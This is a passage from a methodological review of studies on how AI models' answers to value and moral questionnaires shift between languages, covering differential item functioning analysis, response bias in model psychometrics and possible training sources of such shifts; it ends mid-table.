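Won and colleagues tested a different pair of languages and measured gross movement in answers. They wrote 18 dilemmas in Korean, each asking for a choice between two options, such as loyalty and fairness or candour and care. Each model answered every dilemma 40 times, with the option labels swapped in half the runs. Eight American models then answered an English translation: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3.

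The share of answers favouring a given option changed by 0.15 to 0.26 per dilemma, depending on the model, and by about 0.20 on average. Random variation would account for a change of at most about 0.09, and less on dilemmas where a model nearly always chose the same side. The majority choice reversed on two to six of the 18 dilemmas. A net shift would mean little because the dilemmas concern different values and have no common direction.

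Some of this movement may not be a change in values. Won and colleagues show that a model sometimes picks the same letter regardless of which option it labels. Swapping the labels then gives each option half the answers, so the model looks evenly split. If a model did this in Korean but consistently chose one option in English, the item would shift by 0.5 even though its Korean answers showed no preference. Three models, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4, were noticeably more decisive in English, so this may explain part of their movement. The reversed choices are better evidence of a real change.

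The language also affected whether a model reasoned before answering. In a separate test with reasoning allowed, Claude Opus 4.8 reasoned on 150 of 717 tries in Korean and 562 of 720 in English. A difference between its Korean and English answers could come from the extra reasoning in English or from what the model associates with Korean.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, concluded that language made almost no difference. They gave ten models the Portrait Values Questionnaire in English and in a validated Chinese translation. The questionnaire scores Schwartz's ten basic values from 40 short descriptions of people. Five models were American (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-4 and Llama 4 Maverick) and five were Chinese (Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi-K2, Seed-1.6 and GLM-4.5). They correlated each model's ten value scores in English with its ten scores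 in Chinese. The correlations ranged from 0.954 for Seed-1.6 to 0.991 for Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi-K2.

These results show that each model ranked the ten values in much the same way in both languages. The scores themselves may still have changed, because adding a full point to every Chinese score would leave the correlation unchanged. Each value score also averages several items, so opposite changes in those items can cancel out before the correlation is calculated. Even at a correlation of 0.954, if a model's ten scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, they could still typically deviate from a perfect linear match by about 0.3 points.

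Huang and colleagues also report near-perfect agreement between American and Chinese models on 3,000 everyday dilemmas from Reddit. They presented those dilemmas only in English, so the result can't be used to estimate language shifts.

The largest changes come from *Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025). Six models acted as an assistant deciding whether a user should accept money for a delayed appointment. For a 60-minute wait, the researchers varied the offer from €0.10 to €1,000 and estimated the amount at which each model would accept half the time.

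| Model | English | French | Dutch | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €0.37 | €0.52 | €0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €6.14 | €1.72 | over €1,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | €1.82 | €3.95 | €2.59 | €4.26 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €7.40 | €10.88 | €4.76 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €90.32 | over €1,000 | over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €16.34 | €29.99 | €5.94 |

Llama's price rose more than a thousandfold from English to Chinese, while Claude's fell by almost half. DeepSeek-V3, the only Chinese model, was in the middle, with a Chinese price 2.3 times its English one. Prices above €1,000 probably don't measure how much the model values an hour of someone's time. A model that tends to answer "No" in Chinese, whatever the offer, would also produce prices this high.

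The language comparison also uses only one scenario, with one translation per language. Cedro and colleagues collected many answers to it, so the published margins of error are small, but those margins cover only the variation between answers, not between scenarios or translations.

Negru and colleagues concluded from debate statements that models reflect the culture of the country that developed them and mostly keep the same values when the language changes. The claim about culture concerns the level of the scores, while the claim about language concerns how much they shift, so the two need separate evidence.

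The evidence for the first part is weak. The main comparison uses only the statements on which the American and Chinese groups disagreed, which is bound to exaggerate the distance between them. Each group also answered in its home language. Across all the statements, DeepSeek-R1-0528 resembled the American models on power distance.

Negru and colleagues' significance tests for the shift are hard to interpret. DeepSeek's shift of −0.09 on long-term orientation counts as significant, but Qwen's shift of +0.55 on the same statements does not. Only 24 statements bear on that dimension, and one reversed answer to a mildly scored statement would move the average by about 0.08. Negru and colleagues report using bootstrap resampling but don't say whether they resampled statements or answers. Qwen's non-significant result also doesn't show that its values were stable, since 0.55 is a seventh of the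 scale.

### Why the results look so different

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of metric. The average size of the net shift across Negru and colleagues' four models and six dimensions is 0.17 on a scale four points wide, or about 4% of the range. The corresponding figures in *GYROval* are 3% and 4%. The two studies found net shifts of almost the same size, although they used different models, items and languages.

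| Study | Languages | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GYROval* | English, Russian | Average size of net shift | 3–4% of the scale |
| Negru and colleagues | English, Chinese | Average size of net shift | 4% of the scale |
| Won and colleagues | Korean, English | Gross shift | 20% of the scale |
| Huang and colleagues | English, Chinese | Correlation of ten value scores | 0.954–0.991 |
| Cedro and colleagues | English, Chinese | Ratio of prices | From about half to more than 1,000 times |

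The gross shift of 20% in the Korean study is compatible with the small net shifts. Suppose a model reverses its answer to 22 of the 112 scenarios on one axis of *GYROval*, 13 in the secular direction and 9 in the sacred one. Its gross shift would be 0.20, as in the Korean study, and its net shift would be 0.036, the average that *GYROval* found for that axis. *GYROval* does not report gross shifts, so its published figures do not show whether this happened.

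Prices also exaggerate differences because they have no upper limit, whereas a share of answers cannot change by more than 1. If a model becomes slightly less likely to say yes at every amount, the offer needed for 50% acceptance may double or triple.

Item type probably matters too, but the evidence is less clear. An earlier study by the *GYROval* team, which used short questions about Hofstede's dimensions in five languages, found that one model's answers often varied more between languages than different models' answers varied within a language. The team suggests that concrete scenarios make models less sensitive to language. That is plausible, but *GYROval* also used different models and languages and measured different values. The Korean dilemmas were concrete choices too, and models' answers to them still changed a good deal between languages.

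Only *Cash or Comfort?* varies the second language while keeping the models and the item the same. The rank correlation between the models' published prices in English and in the second language is 0.94 for Dutch, 0.89 for French and about 0.46 for Chinese. This pattern would fit the idea that more distant languages disturb the comparison more, but it comes from six models and one scenario. Rank agreement also cannot replace a measure of the size of the shift, because all six models asked for more money in Dutch than in English, one of them more than a hundred times as much, and their order hardly changed.

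### Whether families shift differently

On several subjects, American and Chinese models move in the same direction when the language changes. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tested nine models, from China and elsewhere, that accept both images and text. All nine gave answers closer to the Chinese state's framing when the prompt was in Chinese, by 3.2 to 26.3 percentage points. Two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, scored the answers, and the shift appeared in both sets of scores. The judges may treat the two languages differently, but this could explain the result only if both of them did.

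*Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* also found that models from both countries more often gave answers that assumed Chinese institutions when prompted in Chinese. In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B both generally gave more stigmatising answers about mental illness in Chinese than in English. Haslett and colleagues found that Chinese prompts brought models' answers closer to those of Chinese people.

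Groups of models can shift in the same direction but by different amounts. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) reports shifts for seven model families on a scale of how far a model leans towards China. A positive shift means that the model leans further towards China when the prompt is in Chinese.

| Family | Developer's country | Shift from English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | France | +2.64 |
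| Llama | United States | +0.69 |
| Gemma | United States | +0.61 |
| Yi | China | +0.88 |
| GLM | China | +0.25 |
| Baichuan | China | −0.47 |
| Qwen | China | −0.99 |

The three Western families shifted by an average of 1.31 and the four Chinese ones by −0.08. This apparent interaction is large, but with only seven families it is not statistically significant (p is about 0.12 in an ordinary t-test). Mistral accounts for much of it, and *It's the humans, not the data* warns that the size of Mistral's shift is hard to interpret because the model doesn't follow instructions reliably. When prompted in English, Qwen already leaned strongly towards China, at +2.91, so it had little room to move further. A Chinese model can therefore shift less because it starts closer to the position that Chinese prompts favour.

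Negru and colleagues' indulgence scores also suggest that the language shift differs between American and Chinese models. In Chinese, the scores rose by 0.32 for GPT-4.1, 0.23 for Llama-3-70B and 0.13 for DeepSeek, and fell by 0.09 for Qwen. The gap between the two countries' average shifts is about 2.1 times the standard deviation among models from the same country. With only two models per country, it would have to be about twice as large to be statistically significant. Powdthavee found a clearer interaction between language and model, with DeepSeek giving stricter answers in Mandarin, but that result comes from only one Chinese model.

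Models from the same country often differ as much as models from different countries. In Chinese, GPT-4.1's uncertainty avoidance rose by 0.26, while Llama-3-70B's fell by 0.37. Claude and Gemini also moved in opposite directions in the audit by Jeripity Venkata.

A more consistent pattern concerns particular families. Llama and Mistral models gave the least stable answers on the Swiss referendum questions:

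| Model | Same answer in all four languages |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 83.3% |
| Grok | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.2% |
| Command A | 77.1% |
| Llama | 58.3% |
| Mistral | 50.0% |

Only Llama and Mistral had significant differences between languages after correction for multiple tests. Mistral voted yes on 17% of the questions in German and 82% in Romansh, although it refused 42% of the Romansh ones. Llama and Mixtral, a Mistral model, also had the largest price changes in *Cash or Comfort?*. Mistral had the largest shift among the seven families on the China scale, and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3's score on Xu and colleagues' dilemmas also dropped by a large amount.

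These studies tested different model versions, and the pattern emerged only after the results were known, so it needs a new test. It does not match a split between American and Chinese developers, since Mistral is French and two of the American models were the most stable on the Swiss questions. It also does not show that English-centred families shift more than multilingual ones, because none of these comparisons groups the models by the languages in their training text. A developer's country is a poor substitute for that information.

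Differences in language ability are a plausible explanation. *DEPART* (2026), which analyses tests with correct answers, attributes 7–9% of the variation in scores to some models doing unusually well or badly in particular languages. This is a typical difference of four or five percentage points in accuracy. A model that misunderstands more items in Chinese will give different answers to a values questionnaire, even if its values are the same in both languages. Giving each model a short comprehension test on the same scenarios would help show how much of a family's shift comes from misunderstanding.

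## Find the items that behave differently

A family's language shift is an average over many items, and a few of them can account for most of it. Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis finds these items by comparing each one with the others. It complements a blind audit of the translation because the answers can reveal a change in tone that bilingual readers missed.

Because a model can answer both versions, researchers can compare its shift on one item with its own shift on the others.

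### A response model for value items

Item response models describe how the chance of an answer depends on both the respondent and the item. The simplest is the one-parameter or Rasch model, which suits forced choices:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

P is the probability that the model chooses the option that expresses the value. θ (theta) is the model's trait level, and b is the item's location, the trait level at which both options are equally likely. On an ability test, b is the item's difficulty. On a value questionnaire, a high b means that only models high on the trait usually choose that option.

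The difference θ − b is measured in logits, the natural logarithms of odds. A difference of 0 logits means a 50% chance, 1 logit means 73%, and 2 logits means 88%.

Rating scales need several locations per item. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the graded response model, which gives each item a rising series of thresholds. A scale from 1 to 5 has four thresholds, one for answering at least 2, one for at least 3, and so on. Suppose the thresholds are −2, −1, 1 and 2, and a model's trait level is 0. Its chance of answering at least 3 is 73% and its chance of answering at least 4 is 27%, so it answers exactly 3 about 46% of the time.

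To study language, the researcher treats English as the baseline and adds four terms for the Chinese version:

log-odds in Chinese = θ − b + language + language × family + item × language + item × language × family

The language term is the shift shared by all items and families. Language × family is the extra shift of one family on every item. Item × language is the extra shift of one item in all families, which a mistranslation might produce if it affected every model alike. The last term is the extra shift of one item in one family, and it can make two families seem to differ in their overall language shift. A complete model also has an item × family term, for items that the families answer differently in both languages, but this term cancels when the researcher subtracts the English log-odds from the Chinese ones.

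Models often give the same answer on every try, and the log-odds of 0% or 100% are infinite. Pooling several models helps, as does using the probability that a model assigns to each option. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) fits item response models to right-or-wrong answers and to probabilities. On anatomy questions, a standard measure of misfit was 0.478 with the answers and 0.117 with the probabilities. But commercial APIs rarely reveal these probabilities, as *GYROval* points out.

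### A worked example

Suppose two model families answer a forced-choice questionnaire in English and Chinese. The researcher has chosen some anchor items and wants to test item 7.

| Shift from English to Chinese, in logits | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor items | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Item 7 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Item 7 after subtracting the anchor shift | 0.1 | 1.2 |

The DIF between the families is 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1 logits. A difference of this size would raise a choice rate from 50% to 75%, but would raise a rate of 90% only to 96%, because 90% is already close to the maximum of 100%.

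An extra 25 percentage points on one item raises the average of a six-item scale by about 4 points, but raises the average of a 36-item scale by less than 1 point. A single odd item can therefore shift the result of a short scale much more than that of a long one.

The estimate also needs a lot of data. If both families start at 50% in English and each of the four choice rates comes from 20 independent answers, the standard error of the DIF is about 1 logit, nearly as large as the DIF. With 100 independent answers per rate, the standard error falls to about 0.4 logits. Repeated answers from one model do not count as independent here.

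### Choosing anchors and testing the other items

The safest way to choose anchors is to pick them before looking at the answers. Good candidates are concrete items that several bilingual readers consider equivalent and that have kept their meaning across independent translations. Items that behave alike among people in different countries are also candidates, but they may not behave alike among models, and there are few of them. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026) reports that a World Values Survey scale on liberal ideas of democracy failed scalar invariance across sixty countries. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* cites a warning by Alemán and Woods that the survey's value scales lack even configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies.

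After choosing the anchor items, the researcher subtracts their average shift from every other item's shift. This step, called linking, is necessary because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1 to every trait level and every item location would leave all the response probabilities unchanged.

The researcher then fits the model twice for each item, first forcing the item to shift as much as the anchors and then letting it shift freely. If the second version fits better by more than chance would explain, the item has DIF.

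Leshchikova, Kuskova and colleagues (2026), in *Two-sided receptivity to conversational AI agents in online dating*, applied this kind of test to people. Users of a dating platform answered seven questions in Russian or English about AI agents that would chat on their behalf. Two items functioned differently in the two languages, one on whether users would talk to someone else's agent (p = 0.001) and one about two agents talking to each other before the humans join (p < 0.0000001). Letting these two items differ by language barely changed the estimates for the other items, although only 232 people answered in English.

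The second item also worked differently for men and women. One of its Russian answer options uses a masculine verb form, which may have contributed. Another item had an extra option in Russian, "strange and frightening", but showed no DIF, perhaps because that option was scored zero, the same as another negative answer. Reading the two versions and testing the answers can reveal different problems.

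Testing 36 items at the 5% level would produce about two false alarms even if no item had DIF. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items. The researcher sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and compares the first with 0.05/36, the second with twice that, the third with three times that, and so on. The researcher then flags every item up to the last one whose p-value falls within its limit. If the three lowest p-values are 0.0003, 0.002 and 0.004, their limits are 0.0014, 0.0028 and 0.0042, so all three items are flagged.

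A bad anchor can bias the results for every item. Suppose the researcher had used item 7 as one of ten anchors. The average anchor shift would be 0.31 in family A and 0.42 in family B, so the families would seem to differ by 0.11 logits on every item. The nine good anchors would show false DIF in the opposite direction, and the estimate for item 7 would fall from 1.1 to 0.99. The researcher can correct this by removing flagged items from the anchors, linking the scales again and retesting every item until the list of flagged items stops changing.

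All these tests check for uniform DIF, in which an item shifts by the same number of logits at every trait level. In non-uniform DIF, the shift depends on the trait level. Detecting it requires the two-parameter model, which multiplies θ − b by a slope a, called the discrimination. An item with a steep slope sharply separates models high on the trait from models low on it.

Suppose an item with b = 0 has a slope of 2 in English and 0.5 in Chinese. A model with a trait level of 1 chooses the option 88% of the time in English and 62% in Chinese. For a model at −1, the rates are 12% and 38%. The two changes cancel out, so a test of the average shift does not detect them. An item that many models misunderstand in Chinese could behave like this, because confusion pushes their answers towards 50%.

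### A test on more than 100 models

In November 2026, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard reported a DIF test with models as the respondents (*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*). They gave 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages to 102 models, and 400 multiple-choice knowledge questions in seven languages to 103 models. All the models were open-weight and had fewer than 20 billion parameters.

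Their anchors were the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages. They then tested the remaining items against English with the one-parameter model and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

| | Mathematics | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of tested items flagged | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Range across languages | 34–63% | 21–69% |
| Average size of shift | 1.14 logits | 1.50 logits |

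In Chinese, 26.1% of the knowledge items were flagged, close to the shares for German and Japanese. Swahili had the highest share, at 69%. Across both tests, the average shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points, and by about 38 points among flagged items.

The percentages leave out the anchors. In mathematics, Dhar and colleagues tested 187 of the 250 items, so even if none of the 63 anchors had DIF, about 36% of all items did. They also used the same answers to choose the anchors and to test the other items, and an item's difficulty can change while its difficulty rank stays the same.

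The number of flagged items may be too high because the tests treat the models as independent. The models came from a public Hugging Face leaderboard, which lists about 4,500. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) note that many of these are based on very few pretrained models.

Dhar and colleagues also compared how consistent each item parameter was across languages. They used Kendall's W, which is 1 when every language ranks the items in the same order and close to 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Besides difficulty and discrimination, they estimated a guessing parameter, the chance that a very weak model gets an item right.

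| Parameter | Mathematics | Knowledge, by subject area |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.54 | 0.51–0.66 |
| Guessing | 0.41 | 0.37–0.55 |
| Discrimination | 0.19 | 0.13–0.32 |

Difficulty was the most stable item parameter across languages, and discrimination was the least stable. Noise does not fully explain this instability, because in mathematics, discrimination estimates from two halves of the models correlated at about 0.61 within a language but about 0.10 between languages. Discrimination varied so much that Dhar and colleagues could not find anchors for it and tested only for shifts in difficulty. Non-uniform DIF could therefore be common too.

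### What changes when items have no right answer

Unlike value items, the items in that study have right answers, so its percentages are a poor guide to how many items on a value questionnaire would show DIF. The study still shows that careful item-by-item testing can find many language effects that are not visible in the total score.

When an item has a right answer, the researcher can also check the translation against something outside the response data. If a Chinese mathematics problem is harder because the translator changed a number, the researcher can easily spot and correct the error. With a value item, a bilingual reader may judge two wordings to be faithful even though models answer them differently. The guessing parameter also loses its usual meaning, because a value item has no right answer for a model to guess.

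Dhar and colleagues suggest retranslating or removing items that shift between languages, but removing a value item may hide a real difference. Suppose an item about caring for ageing parents shifts much further in Chinese than the other family items. The translation may be faulty, or Chinese text may contain stronger views on that duty. In the second case, dropping the item would make the model families look more alike than they are. It is better to report the score both with and without the item.

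No study appears to have run a full DIF test by model family and language on value items. Shao and colleagues came closest in their Chinese–English comparison. They fitted a separate equation to each item, with terms for the model, the language and their interaction, but no term for the trait level. Levy Yeyati and colleagues state that their study of the Political Compass does not include a latent-variable test of invariance. Dhar and colleagues ran a DIF test by language but did not divide the models into families.

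### A shift that every item shares

DIF analysis can only show that an item moves differently from the anchors. In the worked example, the anchors moved by 0.3 logits in both families. A real change in the value and a milder Chinese label for "agree" could produce the same answers, so more questionnaire data cannot separate them.

Which items look faulty can depend on the choice of anchors. If ten items move by 1 logit and ten do not move at all, using the first ten as anchors makes the second ten look faulty, and vice versa. The researcher needs a reason other than the answers themselves to prefer one set.

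Reverse-worded items can identify one common source of a shared shift. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separate a respondent's trait from its response bias. A higher trait raises the answers to ordinary items and lowers the answers to reversed ones. A bias towards agreement raises both. On a scale from 1 to 5, with a midpoint of 3:

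trait = 3 + (average on ordinary items − average on reversed items) / 2

bias = (average on ordinary items + average on reversed items) / 2 − 3

Suppose a model averages 4.0 on ordinary loyalty items and 3.6 on reversed ones in English, and 4.3 and 3.9 in Chinese. Its trait estimate is 3.2 in both languages, while its bias towards agreeing rises from 0.8 to 1.1. A questionnaire with only ordinary items would have shown a shift of 0.3 towards loyalty. This method removes the effect of a general preference for agreeing, but other shifts that affect all the items can remain. If the Chinese word for loyalty is more positive than the English one, it will move the ordinary and reversed items in opposite directions, just as a real change in the trait would.

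### Too few families

An item response model needs many respondents. A study of people can recruit a thousand per language, but a study of AI models may have only ten model families. Ten is far too few to estimate a separate slope for every item in every language, so the one-parameter model is usually the only practical choice.

Significance tests also become unreliable with so few groups. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as a common minimum for methods that account for related answers. With 11 to 20 models, a test that should give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time. The correction for multiple tests cannot fix this because it uses p-values that are already too low.

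### Whether models have a trait to match on

Matching models on a trait makes sense only if the items measure something in common, and there are good reasons to doubt that items from questionnaires written for people do so when given to models.

*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 tended to agree both with statements such as "I am extraverted" and with their opposites. On a five-point scale, the average agreement bias was 0.6 points for GPT-4 and 1.5 for the other two, while the human average was close to zero. GPT-4's bias was within the human range, but higher than that of 89% of people. When the models played many different characters, their answers also did not group into the five personality factors found in people.

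Meyer and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale. They gave a 300-item personality inventory to 56 models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. People who scored high on ordinary items tended to score low on reversed ones, with correlations from −0.69 to −0.82 for the five traits, but among models the correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81. For example, models that agreed more with "I worry about things" also tended to agree more with "I keep my cool".

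The share of the differences due to response bias follows from the correlation r:

share due to bias = (1 + r) / 2

For neuroticism, r is 0.68 among models and −0.82 among people, so bias accounts for 84% of the differences among models and 9% among people. A DIF test that matched these models on total score would mostly match them on how readily they agree.

The test for bias also shows why questionnaires can look reliable when they are not. Meyer and colleagues examined 29 scales and tasks on personality and risk-taking. The models' answers to different items agreed closely on those with few or no reversed items, but the agreement fell to about zero on balanced ones.

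These results are less discouraging for the strongest models. Five of the 56 models gave the same number to every item, and all five were open-weight, several of them very small. The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini, Qwen and Grok, had about half the average bias of the open-weight ones, and their bias on agreeableness and conscientiousness was similar to the human median. The bias share also depends on how much the models differ on the trait. If developers train all their models to be agreeable, the models will differ little on that trait, and even a modest bias will account for most of the differences in their scores. Meyer and colleagues did not test value questionnaires, and they caution against concluding that models have no stable dispositions.

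Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, found that models' answers have something in common, but it may not be what the questionnaires were designed to measure. They gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and reduced each questionnaire to one score. A single component explained 47.1% of the variation in those scores, across subjects as different as empathy, mindfulness and the need for certainty.

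The component partly reflects how readily a model claims to have feelings and bodily sensations, and partly how socially desirable its answers are. When asked for a typical human's answers, models disagreed less on many of the items that had separated them. But ratings of what the items mean, including inner experience and social desirability, explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items were linked to the component. Plisiecki and colleagues scored each questionnaire in a way that emphasised the largest difference among models, which may have made a shared component easier to find.

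Models from the same developer could have very different scores on the component. Scores across the 50 models ranged from −10.34 to 8.05. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.52 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.54.

Reversed items also don't fully remove social desirability bias. A model that always gives the admirable answer will agree with "I help others" and disagree with "I ignore others", as a helpful respondent would. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) found that reversing all the items reduced this bias in GPT-4 by about half, from 0.81 to 0.38 points. Translations should therefore keep the same items reversed, or the two versions may differ in how much they encourage admirable answers.

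*MindShift* (2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that the MMPI, a clinical personality inventory, is valid for large language models. It gave the inventory to Qwen-2 and Llama 3 models with prompts meant to raise or lower particular traits. The large models' scores moved in the expected direction at least 95% of the time, and the inventory's own checks identified models that answered inconsistently. This evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that these models can answer consistently when a prompt describes a character. It does not show that two models without such a prompt differ on the trait.

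Contreras (2026) gives a better reply in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Contreras wrote 300 items about things models do, such as refusing requests or adding disclaimers. Answers from 25 models formed five factors that were almost the same in two halves of the data. At least 90% of the items stayed on their original factor when any one developer's models were left out. The verbosity factor, however, changed substantially without OpenAI's four models. The five-factor model also fitted the answers poorly, with a fit index of 0.646, where researchers usually want at least 0.9.

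Contreras also found that the models' descriptions of themselves hardly matched their behaviour, with an average correlation of 0.09 between those descriptions and human ratings of the models' replies. A DIF test is still possible because it needs only a common pattern in the answers, but its conclusion is limited to how models answer questionnaires.

The most direct evidence on values supports the same conclusion. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, gave eight open-weight models two versions of Schwartz's values questionnaire. The two versions ranked each model's values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74. They also ranked each model's values by how likely it was to answer everyday questions with ready-made replies that expressed those values. These rankings had a correlation of only 0.31 with those from the longer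 questionnaire.

Items about the same value drew similar answers on the questionnaire, but this consistency disappeared in the everyday replies. Rewriting the questionnaire items to make the value less obvious also made the answers less consistent. The common trait behind answers to a value questionnaire may therefore come partly from repeated cues in the wording, and a translation that weakens those cues could change how consistent the answers are.

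Together, these studies don't rule out a common trait, but a researcher should not assume one. Before any DIF test, it makes sense to correlate ordinary and reversed items across models, separately in each language. If the correlation is positive, the total score mainly reflects bias, and matching on it would be misleading. If the items still show no common pattern after the researcher removes the bias, there is no trait to match on and the test should not go ahead.

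### What to do when a full test is not possible

If there is a usable trait but too little data, partial pooling can make the estimates more cautious. It estimates all the item effects together and pulls the uncertain ones towards zero, on the assumption that most of them are small:

pooled estimate = raw estimate × τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ (tau) is the typical size of the true effects, and s is the standard error of the estimate for this item. Suppose item 7 has a raw estimate of 1.1 logits, with τ = 0.5 and s = 0.6. The pooled estimate is 0.45 logits, which would raise a 50% choice rate to 61% instead of 75%. Pooling reduces the risk of overinterpreting one surprising item, but it also shrinks real effects, and the estimate of τ is uncertain when there are few families.

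Resampling whole families shows whether the result depends on a particular developer. With three families from each country, only ten different sets can be drawn per country, so the interval is rough. Leaving out one family at a time and publishing each result may be clearer. If the DIF on item 7 disappears when Qwen is left out, the finding applies to Qwen rather than to Chinese models in general.

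When the items have no common trait, the best option is to report each one separately, with no total score. Xie and colleagues publish language differences for each subscale, but opposite shifts within a subscale can still cancel out. A full item profile would give the wording in both languages, each model's choice rate and the number of non-answers. A reader could then see that family B chose the option on item 7 much more often in Chinese, without assuming that the item measures the same value as the other 35.

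## Trace a shift to training

When a language shift persists across translations, option orders and sets of items, it probably comes from the model's weights, which training determined. Which part of training produced it is still unclear, because Chinese web text, English tuning data and a refusal rule for the Chinese market could each produce the same questionnaire scores.

### Five routes from training to answers

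Pretraining text may express different views in different languages, and views can also differ within a language. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) describes a study by Yang and Roberts of Baidu Baike, a Chinese encyclopedia subject to heavy state censorship, and the Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks but does not censor. Yang and Roberts trained a program to represent each word by the words that appear near it. The program associated democracy and elections with more negative words when trained on Baidu Baike than when trained on the Chinese Wikipedia.

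If such content causes a shift, the shift should be largest on subjects where the texts in the two languages disagree. It should also appear in models from different developers, because they train on much of the same web text. A shared shift could also come from a slanted translation or a generally warmer tone in Chinese. Control questions help to rule out the warmer tone. For *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to Chinese and English prompts without knowing which was which. On questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. On other questions, the figure was about 50%.

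The amount of text also matters, partly because a few sources can dominate a language with little text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) finds that state media make up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. But a model does not simply favour the languages it has seen most. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) gave twelve models collections of news articles in which two articles in different languages contradicted each other. Language decided the answer in less than a tenth of cases. In those cases, models rarely chose the Russian version and often preferred Turkish to English, although Turkish is far rarer online.

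Post-training data are another possible source of the shift. If a developer tunes a model mainly in English, its English answers should follow the developer's preferences most closely. Its answers in other languages should follow them only as far as the tuning carries over, so its Chinese answers would stay closer to the Chinese pretraining text. Differences in pretraining content would produce the same gap, so telling the two causes apart requires testing the model before and after tuning.

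Developers may also train a model to meet the rules of one market. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". They prohibit content that incites subversion of state power, endangers national security, damages the country's image or promotes separatism. Under a technical standard from 2024, a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should refuse and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, culture and history.

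Such rules should shift answers on politically sensitive items, through approved answers as well as refusals, and have little effect on items about leisure or ageing parents. State media in the pretraining text should lead to similar answers. Chinese rules did not shape the tuning of American models, yet these models also describe China's leaders more favourably in Chinese. That shift can therefore occur without the rules, though they could enlarge it in Chinese models. The rules also do little to explain the refusals that Shao and colleagues recorded, which were more common in English. Some refusals may come from a separate filter that a company runs around its model, which a researcher can avoid by running the downloaded weights.

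Weaker comprehension predicts less consistent answers on every subject, especially in smaller models and in languages with little training text. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models' moral judgements in six languages with those of people who speak each language. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.62 in Chinese and 0.32 in Hindi. The models could have scored low in Hindi because they understood it poorly, or because they understood it well but their values were closer to those of English speakers. A comprehension test would also help distinguish between these explanations.

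Finally, a developer may train on the outputs of another developer's model, a practice called distillation. A Chinese model trained on an American model's answers would probably acquire some of the American model's values, most strongly in the language of those answers. That could help to explain why the Chinese models tested by Haslett and colleagues answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, but training on the same English web text would lead to the same result. Distillation becomes more plausible if the Chinese model resembles one American model much more than the others. Direct evidence is scarce. According to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*, DeepSeek's report on its V4 models describes distillation within the company but does not confirm the common suspicion that DeepSeek used outputs from GPT or Claude.

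### What developers disclose about languages

To test most of these explanations, a researcher needs to know how much text in each language a model learned from, which developers rarely publish. In its model card for V4, DeepSeek (2026) describes the pretraining data as public web text and licensed datasets, and says its researchers produce the question-and-answer pairs for later training by hand or automatically. The card doesn't include language shares for either stage. The Decoder reports that the two V4 models learned from 32 and 33 trillion tokens and that DeepSeek put more emphasis on multilingual data, but the share of Chinese is still unknown.

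*Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) notes that the technical reports for other leading open-weight models also lack detailed figures on the languages in their training data. Llama 2 is one of the few exceptions, with training data that is 89.7% English and 0.1% Chinese. For newer models, Takase and Honda estimated the shares by having each base model generate 100,000 passages from an empty prompt and identifying the language of each passage.

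| | English | Chinese | Other |
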